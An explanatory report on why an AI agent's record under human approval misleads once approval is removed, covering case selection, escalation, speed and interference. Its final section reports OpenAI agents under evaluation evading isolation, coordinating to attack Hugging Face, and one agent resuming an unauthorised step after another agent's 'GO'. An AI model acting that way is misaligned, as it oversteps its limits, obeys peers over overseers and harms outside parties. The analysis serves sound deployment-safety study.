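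These choices are rarely recorded. Only 20% of the developers said they log or audit their agents' actions, and even a complete log of actions would omit tasks the agent never received.

### Developers who withheld tasks from an experiment

A February update from METR (2026) shows how common such selection can be. METR was testing whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. The 57 participants listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

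When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, though METR thinks only a minority of tasks were missing. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Clerks at the refund desk keep back requests that the agent would handle badly, but METR's developers kept back tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the bias runs in the opposite direction. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them more selective. It estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, though both intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true reductions are likely at least as large as these estimates.

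A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% overall before the adjustment. The values were deliberately chosen to favour a high speed-up, so the estimate tests how much selection could matter and is not a best guess. Nobody has times for tasks that developers never submitted, but METR learned about those tasks by asking, and a retailer could ask its clerks the same question.

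### Reweighting the record to the future case mix

Suppose the retailer sorts its cases into types, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on. Let v_k be the share of type k in the approval record, w_k its share in the work the agent will receive after promotion, and e_k the agent's error rate on that type. Then

error rate in the record = Σ v_k e_k

error rate after promotion = Σ w_k e_k,

with both sums taken over all types. If the e_k stay the same, the retailer can estimate them from the record and average them using the future shares.

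The retailer gets the same answer by weighting each logged case by w_k / v_k. Hard requests will make up 20% of the work but are 2.4% of the record, so each counts 8.2 times. Each easy request counts 0.82 times. The 30 errors on hard requests then count as 246 and the 80 on easy requests as about 66. The total is 312 out of 8,200, or 3.8%. To find the future shares, the retailer has to count the requests that staff kept, which are probably in its order system even if they are missing from the agent's log.

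The corrected rate is less precise than the raw one because it depends heavily on only 200 hard requests. The agent made 30 errors on those requests, so the 95% confidence interval for its hard error rate runs from about 10% to 20%, which puts the overall rate between about 2.8% and 4.8%. The raw rate has a much narrower interval, 1.1% to 1.6%, but it applies to a different mix of requests.

Reweighting also doesn't remove the approvers' effect on the error rate. Suppose approvers catch 80% of the errors on each type of request and never reject a correct refund. Reweighting the outcomes of approved refunds then gives an error rate of 0.84%. To get the agent's own error rate of 3.8%, the retailer has to judge the agent's original proposals, including the ones approvers stopped.

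### Why accuracy depends on which cases are tested

Reweighting assumes that the hard requests the agent will receive resemble those it has already received. Medical researchers know that this kind of assumption often fails for diagnostic tests, because a test's accuracy can vary between groups of patients. This variation is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study can misrepresent a test's performance if it includes too narrow a range of patients.

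Many diseases are a matter of degree, with a cutoff that separates the ill from the healthy, and tests err most often on people near the cutoff. A study that compares very ill patients with healthy people includes few people near the cutoff. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, which would seem more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where more of the pregnant women may be at a very early stage.

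They also work through a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms have the infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time by the hospital figures and 50% by the population figures. Both calculations already use the correct share of infected patients. Reweighting by type would correct only that share, so it would not remove the error.

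*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured the effect in 366 patients who took a dipstick test for urinary tract infection. Before the test, doctors estimated each patient's chance of infection. The patients they rated above 50% had many typical symptoms, and the dipstick found 92% of the infections in that group. It found 56% of the infections among the rest, but that figure is very uncertain, with a published interval from 3% to 79%.

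In an example from police work, people did the selecting. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises research on specially trained officers who judge whether a driver has taken drugs. One study included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and whose impairment was apparent on a brief examination. In a laboratory study, the trained officers were less accurate at lower doses of every drug tested at more than one dose. A dispatcher who passes on only the clear-cut disputes likewise makes the agent's test easier.

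### When reweighting fails

In the refund example, the 200 hard requests were typical of all 2,000. Suppose instead that the dispatcher picked the 200 simplest, and the agent would get 25% of the other 1,800 wrong. It would then make 80 + 30 + 450 = 560 errors on all 10,000 requests, or 5.6%, but reweighting would still give 3.8%.

The retailer can correct this if the log contains the information the dispatcher used to choose cases. If she passed on disputes over small amounts, the retailer can divide hard requests by amount and reweight again. But finer types contain fewer cases each. If 200 hard requests were divided into 20 types, each type would have ten on average.

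If she relied on facts missing from the log, no way of dividing it will help. The same limit applies when approvers know things that aren't recorded in it.

Reweighting can't correct for a type of request that the agent never received. Suppose 500 of the hard requests involve suspected fraud and a rule sends all of them to staff. From the agent's record, the retailer expects 80 errors on the easy requests and 225 on the other 1,500 hard ones. The agent could get anywhere from none to all of the fraud cases wrong, so its overall error rate is between 3.05% and 8.05%. The interval is five percentage points wide because fraud cases make up 5% of the work.

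To narrow it, the retailer has to see how the agent would handle such cases, for instance in shadow runs. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose an evaluation design in which every task has at least a small chance of being replayed by the agent alone, so that no type of task is excluded in advance.

### How promotion changes the cases

Promotion can alter both the shares of different cases and the agent's error rate on each type. If e′_k is the error rate on type k after promotion, the total change is

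Σ (w_k − v_k) e_k + Σ w_k (e′_k − e_k).

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same split for prediction models, separating the effect of a changed mix of cases from the effect of changed outcomes among cases that look the same in the data. Reweighting corrects for the first but cannot reveal the second. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) use a separate term for cases that were rare or absent in the original data, since those data give little or no basis for comparison. They list changes in user behaviour among the reasons outcomes can change for cases that look the same.

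If refunds arrive in seconds instead of days, customers who would not have bothered to ask for one may start to do so. Suppose this adds 3,000 requests a month. If half of them are hard, the agent makes 620 errors in 13,000 requests, and its error rate rises from 3.8% to 4.8%. If all of them are easy, the number of wrong refunds still rises from 380 to 410, but an organisation that watches only the error rate would miss the increase because the rate falls to 3.2%.

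People may also probe the system once they know nobody checks it. During the approval stage, an approver might notice a customer's third claim for a parcel that never arrived. After promotion, customers may discover which wording gets a refund without a photo, and tell others. The agent gets such requests wrong more often than others of their type, because people make them where it fails. If 100 of them arrive each month on top of the 10,000 and the agent wrongly grants them all, the error rate rises from 3.8% to about 4.8%.

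There is little direct evidence on the size of either effect for agents. Some of METR's developers said they attempted different types of task once they had agents, choosing ones that suited AI's strengths, which suggests that people adapt their requests to the tool. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that a deployed agent's performance also sometimes changed when its developers had recorded no new release. In the same deployment, an improvement became visible only after the analysis adjusted for the mix of reviewers. An organisation therefore can't assume that its error rates by type stay fixed just because it hasn't changed the agent.

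### Keeping the same routing after promotion

An organisation that doesn't plan to give the agent the hard cases can reasonably use the standalone error rate of 1.34%, provided staff keep handling the same 1,800 requests after the agent is promoted. The 3.8% rate assumes that the agent takes on those requests too.

The retailer can calculate how large a share of hard requests it can accept. If a share h of the agent's requests is hard, the agent's error rate is 1% + 14% × h. To keep that rate below 2%, hard requests must make up less than about 7% of the agent's work, compared with 2.4% in the record.

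Removing approval may also remove some of the routing to staff. Suppose 600 of the 1,800 requests reached staff only because approvers read them and took them over. Once nobody reads each case, these 600 go to the agent. It then handles 8,800 requests, including 800 hard ones, and gets 200 of the 8,800 wrong, or 2.3%, even though the retailer has not changed any written rule.

Informal routing also depends on who does it. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. If dispatchers differ as much in which cases they give the agent, a new dispatcher could change its case mix without anyone deciding to, though the study measured autonomy rather than choice of cases.

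To keep the routing the same, the retailer would need to do the following:

- Log every request, including those the agent never receives, with the rule or person that diverted it and the reason. Intercom's new reports give such a breakdown for Fin.
- Turn the dispatcher's and approvers' habits into rules that the software enforces, or keep paying people to sort the requests.
- Set a limit on the share of hard requests, such as the 7% above, and restore approval if the agent's work exceeds it.
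- Keep enough staff to handle the diverted requests, so that a backlog doesn't tempt a manager to send them to the agent.

The rules will miss some hard requests, because some look easy until someone investigates. The retailer therefore needs to check a sample of the requests the rules classed as easy.

If the rules for sending an agent's work to people change, accuracy must be recalculated for staff as well as for the agent. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to choose between such rules, points out that a more selective rule may send people harder cases. Estimates of the whole system's performance based on people's past accuracy may then be too optimistic.

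If the retailer later wants the agent to take over the 1,800 requests too, it needs to make a separate promotion decision, because very little of the approval record is relevant to them.

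## Approval does not test whether the agent knows when to stop and ask

During the approval stage, an approver can take over a hard request that the routing rules miss. After promotion, often only the agent can notice that a request is hard and escalate it to a person. The approval stage gives the agent few chances to show whether it would do this.

Suppose a customer returns one of two differently priced blenders from the same order and asks for a refund without saying which one she sent back. One agent guesses which blender it was and proposes the refund. Another asks a clerk to check with the warehouse. While every proposal needs approval, both cases reach a clerk, who can find out which blender came back and refund the right amount. Once the agents can act without approval, the first agent refunds the price of whichever blender it guessed, and no clerk checks it first.

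The approval record can even favour the agent that guesses. Over 100 such requests, about 50 of its guesses are right and are approved unchanged, which raises its unmodified approval rate. The agent that asks interrupts a clerk 100 times and gets no credit for asking. A clerk can judge from the record whether the questions an agent asked were necessary. But the record rarely shows the questions it should have asked, because the approver supplies the answer by editing the agent's work, and the log counts the edit as an ordinary correction.

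### Confidence, coverage and the cost of a question

The simplest way to decide when an agent should hand over a case is to use a confidence signal, a number that tends to be higher when the agent is right. It could be a percentage that the agent states with its answer. The organisation sets a threshold τ. The agent acts alone if its signal s is at least τ, and a person takes the case otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

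coverage(τ) = P(s ≥ τ), the share of cases the agent handles alone

error(τ) = P(wrong | s ≥ τ), its error rate on those cases.

A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the signal is informative, the error rate. Plotting the error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve depends only on how the signal ranks cases, so an agent that states 90% and is right 70% of the time can still have a good curve if its wrong answers tend to get lower numbers than its right ones.

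Suppose two agents each receive the retailer's 8,200 requests and would get 110 wrong. Only one agent's confidence helps predict whether it is right.

| Coverage | Requests handled alone | Wrong refunds, informative signal | Wrong refunds, uninformative signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,200 | 110 (1.3%) | 110 (1.3%) |
| 95% | 7,790 | 44 (0.6%) | about 105 (1.3%) |
| 90% | 7,380 | 22 (0.3%) | 99 (1.3%) |

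These agents would leave much the same record under approval but differ greatly without it. If a clerk needs ten minutes for each escalated request, 90% coverage takes about 137 hours a month, as much as approving every refund at a minute each. With the informative signal, 22 wrong refunds get through, the same number as under approval, provided the clerks handle the escalated requests correctly. At 95% coverage, the retailer halves the hours but lets 44 wrong refunds through. With the uninformative signal, it pays for the same hours with almost no benefit.

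In selective prediction, a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. *READY or Not* traces the optimal rule for abstaining to work by Chow. If a wrong action costs w, a question costs q, and a person always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds q/w. If a question costs 5 dollars of a clerk's time and a wrong refund costs 50 dollars, the cutoff is 10%. An agent that asks at a 2% chance of error wastes clerks' time and lengthens their queue, while one that asks only at 40% lets through errors that a 5-dollar question would have prevented. For a mistake that costs 1,000 dollars, the cutoff drops to 0.5%. To apply this rule, the agent needs confidence figures that are accurate probabilities and also rank cases well.

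Learning to defer also takes into account how well the person would do. The agent should hand over a case only if the person's lower error rate saves more than the question costs. The retailer's agent gets 15% of hard requests wrong, so under the first rule, with its 10% cutoff, it would ask. But staff get 8% of them wrong, so handing one over saves on average 7% of 50 dollars, or 3.50 dollars, which is less than the 5 dollars it costs. If a mistake cost 200 dollars, the saving would be 14 dollars and the agent should hand the case over. To set a sensible threshold, an organisation needs to know the staff's error rate and the costs of mistakes and questions, as well as the agent's error rate.

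### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

*READY or Not*, from Scale AI, measured how well agents' stated confidence works for routing cases. It ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records. One audit question is whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's baseline creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and the time of the scan, track later creatinine values, check for long-term dialysis and apply a clinical standard. It then gives one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous) and states its confidence as a percentage.

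The target was for the agent and its reviewers together to be right in 76% of cases. If a is the share of escalated cases that reviewers get right, their joint accuracy is

coverage × (accuracy on cases handled alone) + (1 − coverage) × a.

The study did not measure a and assumed it was 90%. It then proceeded as follows:

1. It split the cases at random into two halves of 375.
2. On the first half, it chose the threshold with the least review that reached 81% joint accuracy, five points above the target.
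3. It froze that threshold and applied it to the second half.
4. A system qualified if the lower end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval was at least 76%.

The table shows seven of the systems. AUROC here measures how well a system's stated confidence ranks its correct verdicts above its wrong ones.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of confidence | Review needed, a = 90% | Review needed, a = 80% |
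|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% (did not qualify) | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 100% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was nearly uncorrelated (−0.12) with AUROC, which measures this separation. So an organisation could measure an agent's standalone error rate perfectly and still learn little about how well the agent can pick out its own mistakes.

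None of the signals was strong. The best AUROC was 0.711, where guessing gives 0.5. On the half of cases where each system was most confident, the best system was still wrong about one time in six. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence values across all its cases, and no threshold short of full review met the target. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% on the second half with very little review, but it failed because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%.

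Comparisons at a single target can mislead, because a threshold can only fall between values that a system outputs. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its verdicts better than MiniMax M3 but needed nearly twice as much review, because its nearest usable threshold took it well past the target, to 87%. Results also depend on the definition of success. When audits also had to be free of serious procedural faults, the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 roughly halved, with Sonnet 5 needing 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needing 46.9%.

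The assumed success rate of reviewers affects the results even more. If reviewers succeed 80% of the time, nine of the 16 systems have to send every case to a person to meet the 76% target. If they succeed 90% of the time, overall accuracy cannot exceed 90%, because no system's unreviewed verdicts were more accurate than that at any threshold tested.

A 90% success rate is hard to reach because a good escalation signal sends reviewers the cases the agent got wrong. The published figures imply only about 46% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 escalated were right, if its accuracy was the same in both halves. Even if reviewers never changed a correct verdict, they would have to fix about 82% of the wrong ones to reach 90%. Approvers caught far fewer errors on average in the experiments described earlier, although a reviewer who knows the agent was unsure may look harder.

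### Asking in the middle of a task

A confidence threshold applies after the agent has finished. During a longer task, the agent has to notice that a fact is missing, stop, and ask a question that gets the answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, also from Scale AI, tested this on 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026).

They took well-specified tasks from existing benchmarks and created three to five gaps in each by removing facts, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. One database question, for example, refers to "quick pit stops" without defining how quick. The agent could ask questions through a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. In this tool, another language model compared each question with the list of gaps. It returned the missing fact if the question addressed a gap, and otherwise replied that the question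 was irrelevant.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when it was given every fact and then when it had to ask for missing ones.

| Model | Database, facts supplied | Database, had to ask | Programming, facts supplied | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
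| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

When the agent is given the facts, its results resemble those from an approval stage with well-informed approvers. An approver who knows what counts as a quick pit stop corrects the query, so the agent appears able to do the task.

Trinh and colleagues score asking in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that addressed a real gap. They combine them in a score called Ask-F1:

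Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The formula gives a low score to an agent that asks about everything. An agent that resolves 80% of a task's gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. The two GPT models mostly asked too little, with recall between 14% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks but 35% in programming tasks, where about three quarters of its questions were irrelevant. Success rates fall further than recall because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps resolves all four about one time in seven.

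The benchmark exaggerates how often this would matter in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model could nearly always pass when given the missing facts. Many real requests have no such gap. The models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The weakness may also be fixable. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward based on Ask-F1, its questions and success rate both improved, and the gains carried over between programming and database work.

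In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most gaps become apparent only during the work, so a test of whether an agent knows when to ask has to let it work long enough to encounter them. *AgentAbstain* (2026), another recent benchmark, concerns the related question of whether agents know when not to act.

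### How often a coding agent asks in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users supervise Claude Code. New users switched off approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

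Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval was the product's default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting their settings.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of its stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before an action.

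This is some evidence that the agent responds to its own uncertainty, but it doesn't show how many necessary questions the agent failed to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the agent did miss some necessary questions. Some of that information was probably impossible to anticipate, but the agent could have asked for some of it, and a user who is no longer watching can't volunteer it.

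Anthropic also concludes from the study that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself classified the sessions and judged whether they had succeeded, and the remaining interventions may have contributed to the successes.

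### What happens after the agent asks

An escalation prevents a mistake only if someone answers it well and in time. For agents that work alone until they need help, Hsu and colleagues propose measuring the handoff directly. Their list can be applied to a refund that the agent hands over at six in the evening:

- **Trigger accuracy:** whether the case needed a person, and whether the agent stopped on the other cases that did.
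- **Time to acknowledgment:** how long the request waits before a clerk opens it, perhaps at nine the next morning.
- **Time to competent control:** how long the clerk then needs to understand the case well enough to decide.
- **Information transferred:** whether she receives the order, the photos and the unanswered question, or just a note that the agent was unsure.
- **State preservation:** whether the work so far is intact, so that she doesn't issue a refund the agent has already issued.
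- **Actions during the delay:** whether the agent has meanwhile promised the customer a refund or cancelled the order.

The approval stage is poor practice for most of this. An approver already has the case open and has often followed it from the start, so she can answer a question almost at once and needs little explanation. Once the agent works unsupervised, its questions go to someone who is doing other work and has never seen the case. At Taobao, workers who took over after customers had become frustrated had worse results, which suggests that handing off late can undo much of the benefit.

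Having to wait for an answer also changes when an agent should ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that searches longer before asking may avoid interrupting the person. But if it asks early, it can work on other parts of the task while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In this model, giving agents more work they can do without the missing fact can lead them to ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person. An approval stage, where someone is available for every case, doesn't show how long the queue of questions would become.

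The retailer also has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers. Hsu and colleagues require a defined and tested safe state for agents that act with no person on call. For a refund, this could mean holding the payment and telling the customer when to expect a decision. Stopping halfway through a database change may cause damage unless the agent can undo the earlier steps.

### The instructions change at promotion

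During the approval stage, an agent's instructions may include a line such as "a person will review this before it takes effect". When the agent is promoted to acting alone, someone deletes that line and may add a tool for contacting staff and a rule about when to use it. A language model's behaviour depends on its instructions, so the agent may behave somewhat differently from how it did under approval.

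The change could make the agent more or less cautious. An agent that expects review may reasonably offer its best guess and leave the checking to the clerk, then ask more often once the line is gone. Or it may have been writing its doubts in a note to the approver with each proposal, and continue to do so when nobody reads the notes. Leaving the line in would avoid the change, but it would mislead the agent about whether anyone will catch its mistakes.

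Hsu and colleagues tie their evidence to a specific deployment, which includes the model, the surrounding software and its policy settings, the tools and the access rights. Removing a critical control ordinarily voids the evidence, and so does changing the model or surrounding software in a way that could alter tested behaviour. Promoting an agent to unsupervised action removes the approval step and often changes the software as well. By that standard, an organisation should retest the agent with the instructions and tools it will have when it acts alone, and include cases where it should stop.

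## Effects of speed, volume and interaction between actions

An approval stage also limits how fast the agent works. A clerk who approves refunds between other duties might get through 40 an hour, and the agent can't issue them any faster. Without approval, the same agent might issue 6,000 an hour if enough requests are waiting.

The retailer doesn't need that speed for its usual 8,200 requests a month. But it might recall a heater it sold to 60,000 customers and have the agent refund them all. That would take 1,500 hours at 40 refunds an hour, but only ten hours at 6,000 an hour.

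### Wrong actions before anyone notices

Suppose someone enters a wrong tax setting, and a share e of the agent's refunds is now wrong. The agent takes λ actions an hour, and D hours pass before someone notices and stops it. The expected number of wrong actions is

N = λ × e × D.

If an agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, and nobody notices for four hours, the number of wrong refunds depends on its speed. It issues 8 if it processes 40 refunds an hour and 1,200 if it processes 6,000 an hour.

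At best, the retailer can learn only e from the approval record. The rate λ rises after promotion, and D may rise too. A clerk who sees the same wrong tax on three proposals in a morning will probably tell someone, but after promotion the retailer may not find out about the error until a customer complains.

A faster agent's faults also show up sooner. Suppose half of all wrong refunds lead to a complaint, each complaint takes three hours to arrive, and the first one is enough to stop the agent. On average, the agent issues two wrong refunds for each complaint. At 40 refunds an hour, that takes an hour, so D is four hours and N is 8. At 6,000 an hour, it takes 24 seconds, so D is just over three hours and N is about 900. N would have been about 1,200 if D had stayed at four hours. The reduction is only a quarter because most of the delay is the time customers take to notice and write in.

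Identical errors can also be easier to repair than varied ones, since a single database query may find all 1,200. This helps if the agent underpaid customers, but if it overpaid them, the retailer still has to ask all 1,200 for money back.

### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

An organisation can keep human approval but speed it up by letting approvers spend less time on each action. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that did something close to this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

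Pull request volume grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

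The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss incidents and maintenance problems, and that growing volume dilutes the share of reversals. The company was also unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of the tools, so other companies may see different results.

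An approval record from such a period combines early actions that people read closely with later ones they approved without comment or never saw. A retailer that wants to use its record should therefore log how many actions each approver handles per hour. If that number doubled during the approval stage, the share of errors that approvers caught at the start probably doesn't apply at the end.

### Actions that affect one another

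The formula for N treats every action as right or wrong by itself, but some harm comes only from actions in combination. Suppose the agent is allowed to offer a replacement coffee machine instead of a refund, 200 machines are in stock, and the warehouse updates its stock figures every 15 minutes. At 40 offers an hour, the agent makes ten offers between updates, so it can promise at most about ten machines that are out of stock. At 6,000 an hour, it makes 1,500 offers between updates, 1,300 more than the warehouse can supply. Each offer was correct according to the figures the agent had, and an approver would have accepted any of them.

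Refunds may go through a payment service that accepts only 60 calls a minute. An agent that issues 40 refunds an hour stays well below this limit, but at 6,000 an hour it makes 100 calls a minute. Some calls then fail, and the agent's retries add to the load. The retailer's checkout may also start failing if it uses the same service.

Actions can also conflict on one customer's account, for example if one run of the agent refunds an order while another sends a replacement. In a slow approval queue, the refund usually appears in the order history before anyone reviews the replacement.

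Errors with a common cause arrive together. Let W be the number of wrong actions in a batch of n, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two actions in it. If errors are unrelated, ρ is 0. If the actions all go wrong or all go right, ρ is 1. The variance of W is

Var(W) = n e (1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With an error rate of 1% and a correlation of only 0.01, the term in square brackets is 1.39 for a batch of 40, so the retailer would hardly notice the correlation. For a batch of 6,000 the term is about 61, which raises the standard deviation from 8 wrong refunds to 60. The average is still 60 wrong refunds per batch, but some batches will contain far more.

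One agent's output may also be another agent's input. If the refund agent wrongly marks an account as suspicious, a second agent may refuse the customer credit and a third may cancel their subscription. This resembles the way errors compound within one task, except that the error now spreads to other tasks. Suppose each wrong action that takes effect leads other agents to propose r further wrong actions on average. If r is below 1 and nobody intervenes, one original error produces a total of

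1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

wrong actions. With r = 0.9, that is ten. Approvers who catch 80% of wrong proposals reduce r to 0.18 and the total to 1.2, so the approval stage would give little sign of the problem. If r is 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit until something else stops it.

### Why a trial on 1% of cases can mislead

The retailer could test the agent by removing approval for a random 1% of cases. This would reveal errors that affect only their own case, but it can miss interference, where the treatment of one case changes the outcome of another. At 1% of full speed, the agent makes 60 offers an hour, or 15 between stock updates, so it would rarely oversell the coffee machine during the trial.

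Network engineers have the same problem when they test new software on 1% or 5% of internet traffic. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, write μ_T(p) for the average outcome of traffic that uses the new software when a share p of all traffic uses it, and μ_C(p) for the average outcome of the rest. A trial measures

μ_T(p) − μ_C(p),

but the effect of switching everything over is

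μ_T(1) − μ_C(0).

The effect measured in a trial equals the effect of full deployment if no unit's outcome depends on how many others use the new software. In a laboratory test, ten applications shared one link, and each used either one or two connections. In every mix, applications with two connections got twice the data rate of those with one. But when all ten used two, each got the same rate as when all ten used one, and the network had to resend more data. A trial that gave two connections to any share of the applications would therefore have shown a 100% improvement in data rate, although giving two to all of them produced none.

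Interference can also make a good change look bad. Netflix had evidence that capping the quality of video streams relieved congestion when the cap was applied widely. But in a trial on part of the traffic, the capped streams had 5% lower throughput and 5% longer delays, because other streams on the same links used the freed capacity.

Budgets create a similar link between cases. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) describes advertising campaigns that shift a fixed budget towards users who see a better version of the product, so the new version looks better partly because it takes budget from the old one. The bias from such interference can be large, and could account for at least 32.6% of the estimated effect in an Airbnb pricing experiment, according to *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020). If refunds that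 need approval share a daily budget with refunds that don't, those that don't will go out first and look faster, partly because they use up the budget and the others have to wait.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the American broker Knight Capital sent large numbers of unintended orders to the stock market. The system was designed to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send those to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held old code that no longer counted how much of a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders.

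Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the company lost over 460 million dollars. Counting one error per customer order would give a total of 212 errors. The SEC writes that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight's warnings and limits did not stop the system. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. The positions reached about 6.65 billion dollars, so at the average pace they would have passed that limit within a second. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven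 servers where it worked, which reactivated the old code there and made matters worse. Knight later agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight's system was not an AI agent but a program that followed fixed rules. It failed because of a software installation mistake, not because someone had removed approval because of its good record. An AI agent might notice that an order was already filled and stop. It might also make a different mistake each time, which would be harder for a simple check to recognise. The case is evidence about λ and D, which matter in the same way for any program that takes actions.

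### Many agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is unusually well documented evidence of how agents in a large group can influence one another. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills under reduced safeguards, not promoting them from an approval stage, so no approval record had misled anyone about them.

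METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 agents joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly took part.

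Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task but would give the other agents information. METR judges that the group reached results that even a single agent of similar ability running for a long time probably would not have reached. It also says the agents got in each other's way and that the overall benefit of their coordination is hard to determine.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that a step was unauthorised. It continued after another agent posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline. Other agents who read the board refused to take part. The agent that paused might have passed a test that ran one agent at a time.

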